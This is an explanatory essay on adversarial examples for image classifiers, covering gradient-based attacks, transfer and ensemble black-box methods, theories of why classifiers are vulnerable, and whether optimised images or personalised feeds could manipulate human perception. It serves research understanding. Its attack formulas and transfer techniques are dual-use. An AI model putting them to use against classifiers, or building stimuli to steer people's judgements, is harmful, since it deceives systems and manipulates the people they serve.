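# Adversarial examples and whether optimised images could exploit human perception

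## What an adversarial example is, and the argument from machines to people

An adversarial example is an input optimised to make a machine learning system give a wrong answer. Most research concerns pictures. The attacker takes a photograph that an image classifier (a program that assigns a picture a label, such as "pig" or "airliner") labels correctly, and adds a faint pattern, called a perturbation, that a computer has worked out pixel by pixel. The photograph usually looks the same to a person. In Mądry and Kolter's tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, a neural network labelled a picture "pig" with 91% confidence. When a computed pattern, multiplied by 0.005, was added, the network labelled the picture "airliner" with 99% confidence.

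Human vision is also, in large part, a learned system for turning patterns of light into judgements. Could someone therefore compute images that reliably influence what people see, judge or feel? The argument that they could relies heavily on how the attack works on machines.

### From pixels to probabilities

A digital photograph is a list of numbers. Each pixel in a colour photograph has three, for red, green and blue, and each number ranges from 0 to 255. A grey-scale picture needs only one number per pixel, so a picture of a handwritten digit that is 28 pixels by 28 has 784 numbers. An ordinary photograph has hundreds of thousands or more.

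A neural network passes this list through a stack of layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of the numbers from the layer below and puts every sum through a simple curve or cut-off. The weights are the network's adjustable parameters, often many millions of them. The last layer produces one score per class. ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that much of this research uses, has 1,000 classes. To turn scores into probabilities, the network raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total:

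$$P(y \mid X) = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $X$ is the image and $z_y$ is the score for class $y$. The results are all positive and add up to 1. The exponential magnifies differences between scores, so a lead of 5 points means odds of about 148 to 1. A modest change in the scores can therefore move a classifier from near certainty about one label to near certainty about another, which partly explains how it can give a false "airliner" label with 99% confidence. The classifier also has no way to output "none of these", because the probabilities must add up to 1 across the listed classes.

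Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. The usual choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to label $y$ for an image $X$. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) write this as $J(X, y) = -\log P(y \mid X)$ in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. The loss is about 0.09 if the right label gets a probability of 0.91, and 4.6 if it gets 0.01.

The gradient is the list of rates at which the loss changes when each weight is raised very slightly. It points in the direction in which the loss increases fastest, so training takes a small step the opposite way, recalculates the gradient, and repeats this over many labelled images. Backpropagation uses the chain rule of calculus to compute the whole gradient in a single backward pass through the layers, without testing each weight separately.

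An attacker can extend the same gradient calculation to the pixels. In *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) contrast training, which adjusts the weights while holding the images fixed, with an attack, which adjusts the image while holding the weights fixed. For each pixel value in the photograph, the gradient gives the direction of change that makes "airliner" more probable, and how much a small change in that direction raises the probability.

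### Finding the perturbation

Suppose the attacker wants the network to give photograph $X$ the label $y_{\text{target}}$. The problem is then

$$\min_{X_{adv}} \; -\log P(y_{\text{target}} \mid X_{adv}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert X_{adv} - X \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The task is to find the altered image for which the target label is most probable, without changing any pixel value by more than ε. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) posed nearly the same problem in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, but they required the largest change to equal ε so that all the perturbations in a condition had the same maximum.

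This is a targeted attack, which aims for a single chosen wrong answer. An untargeted attack accepts any wrong answer and only increases the loss on the true label. Kurakin and colleagues point out that with 1,000 finely divided classes, this often produces an uninteresting mistake, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. The distinction also applies to people. Blur or glare can make a person misread a picture, but making them misread it as a particular thing chosen in advance would be a different effect.

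The limit ε is the perturbation budget. Researchers mostly measure it in one of two ways. Writing $\delta$ for the perturbation,

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \lVert \delta \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The ℓ∞ size of a change is the most that any single pixel value moves, and the ℓ2 size is the length of the whole change. If every value in the 784-number digit moves by 2, the ℓ∞ size is 2 and the ℓ2 size is 56, which is 2 times the square root of 784. An attacker with an ℓ2 limit of 56 could instead move a single value by 56, which would leave a visible speck. Both sizes are only convenient stand-ins for what a person notices. Kurakin and colleagues kept ε to 16 or less in most of their experiments because people perceive changes of that size, if at all, as slight noise.

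The cheapest way to spend an ℓ∞ budget comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Their fast gradient sign method takes one step:

$$X_{adv} = X + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X, y_{\text{true}})\big)$$

The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so every pixel value moves by exactly ε in whichever direction raises the loss. A targeted attack instead lowers the loss for the target label, so $y_{\text{target}}$ replaces $y_{\text{true}}$ and a minus replaces the plus. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated the method on an ImageNet classifier with ε of 0.007. This value is on a different scale from the 16 above, and was about the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image file can store.

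One step has a weakness, which is that the gradient describes the loss accurately only close to the starting image. The repeated-step method therefore takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

$$X^{(n+1)} = \text{clip}_{X,\varepsilon}\Big\{ X^{(n)} - \alpha \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_X J(X^{(n)}, y_{\text{target}})\big) \Big\}$$

The clip operation keeps each pixel value within ε of the original. Kurakin and colleagues used a step α of 1, so at ε = 16 the procedure ran for 20 steps. This procedure became the standard attack under the name projected gradient descent, usually starting from a random point within ε of the original image.

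Kurakin and colleagues ran both methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, and careful optimisation lowered the network's accuracy far more than a larger change did. The one-step method halved the rate at which the network's first guess was right, even at the smallest ε they tried, which was 2. Raising ε had almost no further effect until it reached 32, and accuracy approached zero only at an ε of 128, when people could not recognise the pictures either. The repeated-step attack aimed at the least likely label made the network misclassify most images at a fairly small ε.

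### Early history

Security researchers encountered the problem well before deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that changing a few well-chosen words in a spam email could get it past a simple filter while leaving it readable. In 2013 Biggio, Corona and colleagues introduced gradient descent to these attacks in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (a conference paper posted online in 2017). They altered an image of a handwritten "3" so that a classifier read it as a "7", and they got malicious PDF files past detectors, the simplest of which nearly always failed once 5 to 10 innocent keywords were added. The same year Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, reported the effect in deep networks and coined the term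 "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest ℓ2 change that would produce a chosen label, and got a network to label a series of unrelated photographs "ostrich". In 2014 Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the one-step method, which needed so little computation that attacks could be run by the thousand.

The 2013 papers show that an attack can fool a machine with or without adding anything to the picture that a person would recognise. Szegedy and colleagues compared their optimised perturbations with random noise on handwritten digits. A classifier was still right 51% of the time when the noise was so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, but an optimised change about a sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero. Biggio and colleagues ran two versions of an attack that made a classifier mistake a "3" for a "7". The direct version produced an image that barely resembled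 a "7". The other version also rewarded likeness to real examples of the target class, and its image looked like a blend of a "3" and a "7".

### What the attacker knows, and how defenders train

All these formulas use the gradient, and computing it requires the model's weights. An attack with full knowledge of the system's internals is called white-box. A black-box attacker lacks that knowledge and can at most submit inputs and observe the answers. Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker knows something about the target. Anyone attacking an image classifier knows that the inputs are pixels and that a system for sorting animals learned from pictures of animals. Similarly, nobody can read off the connection strengths in a stranger's visual cortex, but an attacker knows roughly what people have spent their lives looking at. Black-box attacks are practical because the attacker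 can often optimise an input on a surrogate, a different model that is open to inspection, and the result frequently transfers to the real target.

The most direct defence is to train on attacked images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this adversarial training as one problem nested inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \Big[ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

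It reads most easily from the inside out. For an image $x$ with true label $y$, the inner maximum is the worst loss $L$ that any perturbation within the budget can cause. The $\mathbb{E}$ averages that worst case over the data, $\mathcal{D}$. The outer minimum looks for the weights $\theta$ that make this average as small as possible. In practice a training run does the following over and over:

1. Draw a batch of labelled images.
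2. Attack each one with the repeated-step method, using the weights as they currently stand.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the attacked images, with the correct labels attached.

Danskin's theorem, which concerns min-max problems, justifies the third step only when the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) in the weights, and for deep networks it isn't. The recipe works anyway, but every update now includes an entire attack, and the network has to be larger. An early version by Goodfellow and colleagues, which used one-step attacks, cut a digit classifier's error on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues trained networks that, under the team's strongest white-box attacks, were more than 89% accurate on digits but only 46% accurate on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

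This procedure produces a robust classifier. Small perturbations change its answers less than they change those of a standard classifier, which is trained only on ordinary images, but the protection covers only the kind and size of change used in training. Robust training also has a side effect that matters for research on people. Mądry and Kolter show that the pixel changes a robust classifier responds to tend to look like something recognisable, while those a standard classifier responds to look like static.

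### The argument about people

The definition of an adversarial example needs some care when applied to people, and Elsayed and colleagues clear up two misunderstandings about it. First, an adversarial example causes a mistake, which is different from a disagreement with human judgement. If human judgement set the standard, then by definition nobody could fool a human. Second, the change can be visible, as any change that alters what a person sees must be. For their experiments, they took the true class to be the label people had given the unaltered picture, and kept the perturbations small enough that viewers with unlimited time would still give that label.

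Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote that 2018 paper, stated the worry plainly in a short talk, *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, at an event held by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI in December 2023. He names the targeted manipulation of people as one of his largest fears about AI in the medium term. He describes looking up after two hours of scrolling through Twitter, where a simple algorithm only rearranges what other people have posted. He says "I wouldn't stand a chance" against video, audio and text generated live for his particular brain from his own online history. He cites adversarial examples as an indication that such fine control over a neural system is possible. An attacker can make a machine label a bear as a truck, which raises the question of whether people have a similar weakness.

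Sohl-Dickstein then tried it on the audience. He showed two nearly identical pictures, neither of a cat, and asked which looked more like a cat. The first had a perturbation that made computer vision models label it "truck", and the second had one that made them label it "cat". By his estimate, about 50% more hands went up for the second, which would be a split of roughly 60 to 40. In the controlled experiments behind the talk, the bias was much smaller, at 2 to 3% when no pixel value changed by more than 2 levels out of 255. Elsayed and Mozer (2024), in *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too*, describe the same work and add that participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. Sohl-Dickstein concluded that "we should worry more about manipulative superstimuli targeted at us", meaning stimuli that affect people more strongly than anything they would ordinarily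 encounter.

Spelled out, the reasoning has five premises:

1. Optimised inputs can steer learned classifiers.
2. The cause is general. It comes from learning to perceive high-dimensional input (input made up of very many numbers), whatever the particular network.
3. Human perception shares that cause.
4. An attacker can find the inputs without access to the brain's wiring.
5. The effect on people is strong and lasting enough to change a judgement, a feeling or an action.

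If all five premises hold, someone could use optimisation to build images that exploit human perception. But this is an argument by analogy, and support for one premise does not necessarily support the next.

The first is about as well established as anything in machine learning. Attacks have worked for more than a decade, and theorists are still extending the result, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), which covers the type of network long standard in image recognition. Whether the second and third hold depends on why the weakness exists, and not all the proposed explanations apply to brains. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the weakness to the way many tiny changes add up in systems that behave almost linearly. That explanation covers spam filters as well as deep networks, but it may or may not cover human vision, in which the cortex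 has far more feedback connections than feedforward ones and the eye sees sharply only at the centre and never stays still for long.

The fourth premise can fail while the third holds. Elsayed and colleagues raise the possibility that people with unlimited viewing time are highly vulnerable to *some* perturbations, but not to those an attacker can compute on today's feedforward networks. Conversely, an attacker who can watch how people respond might find effective images by trial and error, even if the brain's weak points have nothing to do with a classifier's.

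That possibility is closer to what Sohl-Dickstein fears than the experiment he showed. "Targeted" technically means that the attacker has chosen the wrong answer, but in his talk it refers to the victim, a particular person with a particular history. (Biggio and Roli avoid this confusion by using "specific" for errors and "targeted" for victims.) The cat-and-truck images were not made for anyone in the room. A personalised video feed has no original to stay close to, so it isn't limited to small perturbations. The feed could be dangerous even if faint perturbations never do more than sway a near-random guess, and a real 2 to 3% bias in a forced choice is weak evidence about the feed.

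Machines and people differ most plainly on the fifth premise. Elsayed and Mozer note that the classifier no longer labels the altered vase a vase, while people still see one. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues had illustrated a successful attack on people with a politician's photograph, altered so that voters find the face unusually trustworthy or untrustworthy, with an election at stake. But voters can look at a photograph for as long as they like, and the perturbations in that study generally fooled people only when the picture was on screen for a fraction of a second.

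## Why learned classifiers are vulnerable, and whether the reasons apply to brains

Researchers have known about adversarial examples in deep networks since 2013 and still disagree about the cause. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, and Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, note the lack of consensus and propose different explanations. Some explanations apply to any system that classifies high-dimensional input and sometimes makes mistakes, which includes the brain. Others depend on how engineers build and train networks.

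### Many tiny changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear. In 2014 researchers usually suspected instead that the networks were too irregular, with decision rules that changed erratically between one training image and the next.

The simplest case is a score that multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results. A common input size for ImageNet classifiers is 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, which makes $n$ = 150,528 numbers. Suppose that all the weights have the same size $m$, some positive and some negative, and that the attacker may move each number by ε. The attacker moves a number up where its weight is positive and down where its weight is negative, so every change pushes the score the same way. Random noise of the same size pushes up as often as down, and most of it cancels:

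$$\Delta_{\text{aligned}} = \varepsilon m n \qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{random}} \approx \varepsilon m \sqrt{n} \qquad\qquad \frac{\Delta_{\text{aligned}}}{\Delta_{\text{random}}} \approx \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 388$$

With $m$ = 0.01 and ε = 1, typical noise moves the score by about 4 and the aligned perturbation moves it by about 1,505. Both change every number by exactly 1, so they are the same size by either the ℓ∞ or the ℓ2 measure. The ratio of the aligned perturbation's effect to the noise's effect grows with the number of inputs, and is only 28 for a handwritten digit with 784 pixels.

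This arithmetic explains why random noise has little effect on classifiers, and why training on noise doesn't protect them from adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues trained digit classifiers on two kinds of random noise, and they still got 86% and 90% of adversarial examples wrong, against 89% after ordinary training. The arithmetic also explains why very simple models fail. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with 1.6% error misclassified 99% of adversarial examples. On this account, deep networks have the same weakness because designers choose nearly linear components, which are easier to train.

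The strict version of the linear account has not held up. Many networks divide the space of possible images into a vast number of regions and apply a different linear rule in each. If linearity alone explained adversarial examples, a photograph and its adversarial version should fall in the same region. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they usually don't, and that a straight line in the attack direction crosses more region boundaries than a line in a random direction. Salvatore and colleagues add that a linear account doesn't easily explain why repeated-step attacks beat one-step attacks by so much. A looser version is still plausible, since a path with many small bends can be fairly straight overall.

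Neurons also add up many inputs, so the looser version extends to brains. It implies that people have adversarial examples wherever their visual system responds roughly in proportion to small changes, and that the effective directions depend on each person's own synapses. It also implies that strong departures from linearity should protect against them. *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks* (2017) therefore proposed forcing a network's units to saturate, so that their output levels off and small input changes hardly affect it. This was an engineering proposal, not a test of brains. Saturation can also let a network pass a gradient-based test without being robust, because a flat response leaves the attack no gradient to follow. Reddy, Pant and colleagues (2020), in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness*, note that many defences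 looked good at first and later proved ineffective.

### Predictive patterns that people do not use

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that the cause lies in the photographs. Training rewards a classifier only for being right, so it will use any pattern that predicts the label. To recognise a cat, it can use the ears, but it can also use a faint texture that happens to be more common in cat pictures. A tiny change to the image can reverse that texture.

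They made this precise for a task with two labels, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. A feature $f$ is any number computed from the image, scaled to average zero. It is useful if it tends to agree with the label, and robustly useful if it still does after an attacker has picked the worst permitted perturbation δ:

$$\text{useful: } \; \mathbb{E}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big] > 0 \qquad\qquad \text{robustly useful: } \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta} \; y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] > 0$$

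Features that pass the first test and fail the second are "non-robust". To show that photographs really contain them, the team built a training set that looks mislabelled from end to end:

1. Take a photograph, say of a dog, and choose another class, say "cat".
2. Add a small perturbation that makes a standard classifier answer "cat".
3. File the picture under "cat", though to a person it still shows a dog.
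4. Train a new classifier on nothing but such pictures.
5. Test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

When the team chose the wrong classes at random, the new classifier got 63.3% of images right on CIFAR-10, where guessing gets 10%, and 87.9% on a reduced version of ImageNet. Classifiers trained on the true labels got 95.3% and 96.6%. If perturbations were meaningless quirks of one network, the new classifier should have done no better than guessing.

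One objection is that the perturbations might also add some visible features of a cat. Gabriel Goh measured this leakage and found a small amount. The team's other version of the experiment largely answers this objection. It gave each class one fixed wrong label, with every dog labelled "cat", so a classifier that relied on the visible animal would call real dogs cats and fail the test. The new classifiers still scored 43.7% and 64.4%, so the perturbations must carry real information about what cats look like in photographs, though in a form that people don't recognise.

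This also suggests why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Networks trained on similar photographs learn similar fragile patterns, so a perturbation that reverses those patterns fools them all. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled set, and the designs that learned more from it were also easier to fool with adversarial examples made using the original network. They acknowledge that this account doesn't cover every case. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that carry no useful pattern. These didn't transfer, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful.

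Gorton and Lewis have since offered a different reading of the same experiment. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by letting their internal directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The overlaps do little harm on ordinary images, which activate few features at a time. But an attacker can activate many features slightly, so that their small effects on one target feature add up. This is the same arithmetic Goodfellow applied to pixels, now applied to features inside the network. In toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, increasing superposition made the networks more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In a real image classifier, ResNet-18, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse, and had to measure superposition indirectly. A repeated-step attack on ResNet-18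 raised the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351.

Whether optimised images could influence people depends partly on why people ignore the fragile patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) suggests two possible reasons: our eyes may be too coarse, or our minds may be unable to grasp fine patterns spread across a whole image. If the eye cannot resolve a pattern, optimising it will not make it work on anyone. But if the eye passes the pattern on and the brain gives it little weight, people should lean slightly in the same direction as the machine, most visibly when nothing else settles the choice. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) built their experiments around that possibility in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*.

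### Errors that lie close by

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, started from a humbler failing, which is that classifiers sometimes misread grainy pictures. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to every value in a photograph, and suppose that the classifier gets a fraction μ of the noisy copies wrong. If the classifier is linear, the distance from the clean photograph to the nearest error is

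$$d = -\sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations. For an error rate of 1% it is −2.33, so with σ = 0.1 the nearest error lies 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy lies much further out, at $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, which for a CIFAR-10 picture with 3,072 values is 5.54. A 1% failure rate at a distance of 5.54 therefore implies an error more than 20 times closer. The reason is a peculiarity of high-dimensional spheres. Almost all of the surface lies near the equator, so a flat cut that removes even 1% of it has to pass close to the centre.

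Real networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues measured several, and most of the errors they found lay at about the distance that the formula predicts. For one picture of a panda, an ImageNet classifier labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula put the nearest error at 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. (An untargeted attack found a different error, "indri", only 0.024 away, so the formula is a rough guide.)

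They also applied the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, a theorem that needs no assumption about the classifier's shape. If a classifier gets a fraction μ of the noisy copies wrong, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within a distance $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. The theorem covers only pictures that are already noisy, so the claim about clean photographs rests on the measurements, which nobody has made on a person.

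Veerabadran and colleagues take the result to apply to any classifier, "human or machine". Taken literally, this implies that surprisingly small changes could make a person misread a noisy image. Suppose a person misreads 1% of full-size photographs when they contain noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Half of those noisy photographs would then lie within a Euclidean distance of 0.47 of an image that the person misreads. Spread evenly over a photograph's 150,528 values, that distance is a change of about a third of a grey level per value, which is less than an ordinary image file can store.

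But the theorem requires a fixed set of misread pictures, and people may not have one. Someone who presses the wrong key once in a hundred trials, whatever is on the screen, has a 1% error rate but no fixed set of pictures they misread. Human errors are presumably a mixture of such lapses and real misreadings, and the theorem applies only to the misreadings. It also doesn't provide a way to find the nearby error.

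Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, used related mathematics to ask how large a smooth classifier must be. They measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. For a model with $p$ parameters, trained on $n$ examples of $d$ numbers each, they proved that roughly

$$\text{Lip}(f) \;\gtrsim\; \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

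The proof has three assumptions. The model's output must vary smoothly with its parameters, whose values must not be enormous. The labels must contain some noise, and the model must fit the training data with less error than that noise alone would produce. The data must come from a distribution that satisfies isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function takes nearly the same value on almost all inputs, or from a mixture of several such distributions. Under these conditions, a model just big enough to memorise its data, with $p$ about equal to $n$, has a Lipschitz constant of order $\sqrt{d}$, which is again 388 for a full-size photograph. To keep the constant small, the model needs about $d$ times more parameters.

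Bubeck and Sellke estimated that a good robust ImageNet classifier would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while the networks people were then training for robustness had 0.1 to 1 billion. They called the estimate highly speculative, partly because it depends on a guess about how many dimensions photographs really vary in.

Much of the bound's strength comes from the isoperimetry assumption. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops it, and the bound falls to $\sqrt{n/p}$, so about as many parameters as examples may be enough for a robust fit. Another bound, which holds for any data, grows only as $n^{1/d}$. For 14 million full-size photographs, this is about 1.0001 times a constant factor, which is hardly a constraint. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) extends that bound to the gap between robustness on training data and robustness on new data. Its order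 stays the same unless the analysis covers only models with small errors.

None of this predicts that people are fragile. The law gives the minimum size a system needs to be smooth, and the human brain, with about 100 trillion synapses, is far above Bubeck and Sellke's figure for ImageNet. But a system of sufficient size is not necessarily smooth, and nobody knows what $n$ would be for a lifetime of seeing.

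The newest geometric account comes from Salvatore and colleagues. They object that the number of pixels, which older theories blamed, can't explain why some networks are much more robust than others trained on the same pictures. They studied the set of all images that a network confidently assigns to a class. To sample it, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network's confidence reached a threshold, which was 90% in most experiments. For a standard ImageNet classifier, the resulting images varied in over 130,000 of the 150,528 possible directions, while real photographs of a class varied in about 20. A set that spreads in almost every direction passes close to almost every point, so any photograph is close to images that the network confidently classifies as a cat, and to others that it classifies as an airliner. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the more robust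 ones had sets with fewer dimensions, down to about 250. The sampled images started to look like horses, dogs or deer only in the most robust networks, and only for a few classes.

The human side of that comparison is weaker because the figure of 20 describes only photographs, and people recognise cats in many other images. If faint static is added to a picture of a cat, we still see a cat, whichever of the 150,528 directions the static takes. A fair comparison would start from noise and change it until a person was 90% sure it showed a cat, which Salvatore and colleagues did not try. Their result is good evidence about networks, but it doesn't show how close a picture of a dog is to the nearest image a person would call a cat.

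### Too little data, or the wrong kind of network

Another explanation is that networks are trained on too few examples. Salvatore and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Schmidt and colleagues that, in a simplified model, robust learning takes more examples than ordinary learning, and that the number needed grows at least as fast as the square root of the dimension of the data. Adding synthetic images to the training set improves defences, which partly supports this explanation. However, More and colleagues describe how continued adversarial training without more data can keep improving robustness on the training images while reducing it on new ones.

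People learn from years of moving, three-dimensional scenes, whereas most classifiers learn from still photographs. If classifiers are vulnerable mainly because they have too little data, or because of some feature of current designs that brains lack, people should be much less vulnerable.

But vulnerability doesn't seem to require any training. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) concerns networks with random weights, which have adversarial examples even though they have learned nothing. In the argument about people, the weakness came from learning, so it looks more general than that argument requires. Knowing that the weakness is general may not help an attacker much, because a perturbation that fools one random network exploits that network's particular weights, and there is no reason to expect it to work on anything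 else.

### What brains have in common with classifiers

The argument for a shared cause is that human vision is largely learned, takes in a very large number of signals at once, and makes mistakes. The linear and geometric accounts of adversarial examples rely mainly on these three properties.

A model of the fruit fly's visual system provides a more specific reason to take the idea seriously. In *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026) attacked a network of 45,669 neurons connected according to the fly's mapped wiring. Its task was to tell whether an approaching object would hit or miss. The model coped with flicker and random noise, but its accuracy collapsed when the team optimised the texture on the object's surface.

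Flies judge motion partly by correlating the brightness at one point with the brightness at a neighbouring point a moment later. Garcia-Duran and colleagues found that the adversarial textures inverted this correlation, so an approaching object produced signals of the wrong sign. The reverse-phi illusion also inverts it. When a moving pattern swaps black and white from one frame to the next, flies, macaques and people all perceive it moving backwards. The team also made the model fail with textures optimised only to invert the correlation, without using the network.

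So one known illusion and one adversarial attack exploit the same computation. Nobody in this study showed the textures to a living fly, and detecting motion is very different from recognising a cat or deciding whether to trust a face. Still, the result makes it harder to argue that only artificial systems are vulnerable to adversarial examples.

### What might protect a brain

The most obvious difference between brains and most image classifiers is feedback, because the classifiers pass signals in only one direction. Garcia-Duran and colleagues found that RAFT, a motion-estimation network that refines its answer over repeated passes, resisted white-box attacks better when it ran more passes. This is evidence that feedback is a partial defence in one kind of model, but it doesn't measure how much the far richer feedback in the human cortex contributes.

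Researchers have also tested whether the eye's uneven resolution protects networks. Reddy and colleagues sampled each picture densely around one point and sparsely elsewhere, as the retina does, and averaged a network's answers over five such points. They let the attack follow the gradient through the whole process. Accuracy under attack rose by up to about 30 percentage points when the attack could change each pixel value by at most 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 5 levels out of 255). The benefit disappeared when larger changes were allowed, and adversarial training protected better at every size of change. In their review *Foveation* (2026), Pramod and Deza still class this kind of protection as an open hypothesis.

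Those five points were also fixed in advance. People move their eyes freely, so an attacker can't know where they will look. But an attacker can allow for the effects of the retina. Veerabadran and colleagues, for example, put an artificial retinal blur in front of the networks they used to compute their perturbations.

Similar experiments have tested two smaller-scale mechanisms. Neurons respond a little differently each time to the same stimulus, and *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) reports that such randomness made both visual and auditory networks more robust, though they performed somewhat worse on clean input. *Retina gap junctions support the robust perception by warping neural representational geometries* (2026) describes a similar benefit from imitating gap junctions, the direct electrical links between neighbouring cells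 in the retina. The benefit vanished when the training gradient could pass through the imitation retina. All these experiments show that a biological mechanism can help an artificial network, but they can't show that the same mechanism protects people, or even that people are well protected. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports that neurons in living monkeys were about as sensitive to adversarial attacks as robustly trained networks.

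Veerabadran and colleagues list the use of several senses among the differences between people and machines, but they do not test whether it protects people from adversarial examples, so that argument rests on plausibility. Touch and hearing would help someone who doubts whether an object is real, but they offer little help with a picture on a screen, where the only evidence of what it shows comes through the eyes.

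The evolutionary argument is also a conjecture. Prey that blend into bark, and harmless insects that look like wasps, are in effect attacking their predators' vision. Predators that see through the disguise eat better and leave more offspring. Over many generations this resembles adversarial training, with the prey supplying the attacks. If our ancestors went through enough of it, human vision might have become resistant to adversarial examples.

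The analogy between evolution and adversarial training has limits. Adversarial training protects against the kinds of change a network was trained on, and evolution could supply only patterns that a body can grow, which must work from many angles and in changing light. A faint pattern computed pixel by pixel for a flat screen is very different. Camouflage and mimicry also still work, so the training has not made predators immune. The fly model also gives no sign that evolved wiring is especially robust. Garcia-Duran and colleagues compared it with networks that kept the same cell types but not the exact connections, and those networks withstood almost every disturbance better, though the fly's wiring was good at saving computation.

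### Having adversarial examples and sharing them

Veerabadran and colleagues accept that human errors may make some adversarial examples unavoidable, but these need not be the same ones that fool machines. Linearity and geometry imply only that errors lie nearby, in directions that depend on each system's own connections, so two systems could have many weak points without sharing any. Superposition implies much the same, unless brains and networks pack their features in similar ways. Only the account of Ilyas and colleagues gives a reason to expect overlap, because it places the fragile patterns in the photographs themselves, where any system that learns from similar scenes might pick them up.

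Experiments that show people images altered to fool a classifier therefore support only limited conclusions. If the alteration has no effect on volunteers, that is evidence against weaknesses shared by people and classifiers, but not against weaknesses specific to people. If it shifts volunteers' answers towards the classifier's, they do share some weakness, but people could still be far less sensitive to it.

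## How a system can be attacked without seeing inside it

Nobody can compute a gradient through a living brain, so anyone designing an image to exploit human perception would have to develop it on another system and hope it also works on people, or show people many images and learn from their responses. The fourth premise of the argument about people is that at least one of these methods works. Attackers of black-box machines have the same two options, so their results are the best available guide to what each method requires.

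The share of adversarial examples that transfer ranges from a few percent to almost 100%, depending on the models and the data, according to *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018), the report of a contest between attackers and defenders of image classifiers.

### Attacking several models at once

An attack's success also depends heavily on whether the attacker wants a particular mistake. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, took five ImageNet networks and 100 photographs that all five labelled correctly. They first computed untargeted perturbations, which aim for any wrong label, on one network. The other networks then labelled only 5% to 39% of the photographs correctly. For targeted perturbations, the team chose a wrong label for each photograph, far from the true one. The attacked network gave that label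 every time, but the other networks gave it for only 0% to 4% of the photographs.

The team's remedy was to optimise one image against several networks together:

$$\min_{X_{adv}} \; -\log \Big( \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i \, P_i(y_{\text{target}} \mid X_{adv}) \Big)$$

$P_i$ is the probability that network $i$ gives to the target label, and the weights $\alpha_i$ are equal and sum to 1. When Liu and colleagues optimised against four networks and tested on the fifth, the fifth gave the chosen label for 11% to 46% of the photographs. The perturbations were fairly large, typically about 30 levels out of 255. Their size doesn't explain the gain, because larger perturbations optimised against a single network had not made the target label transfer any better.

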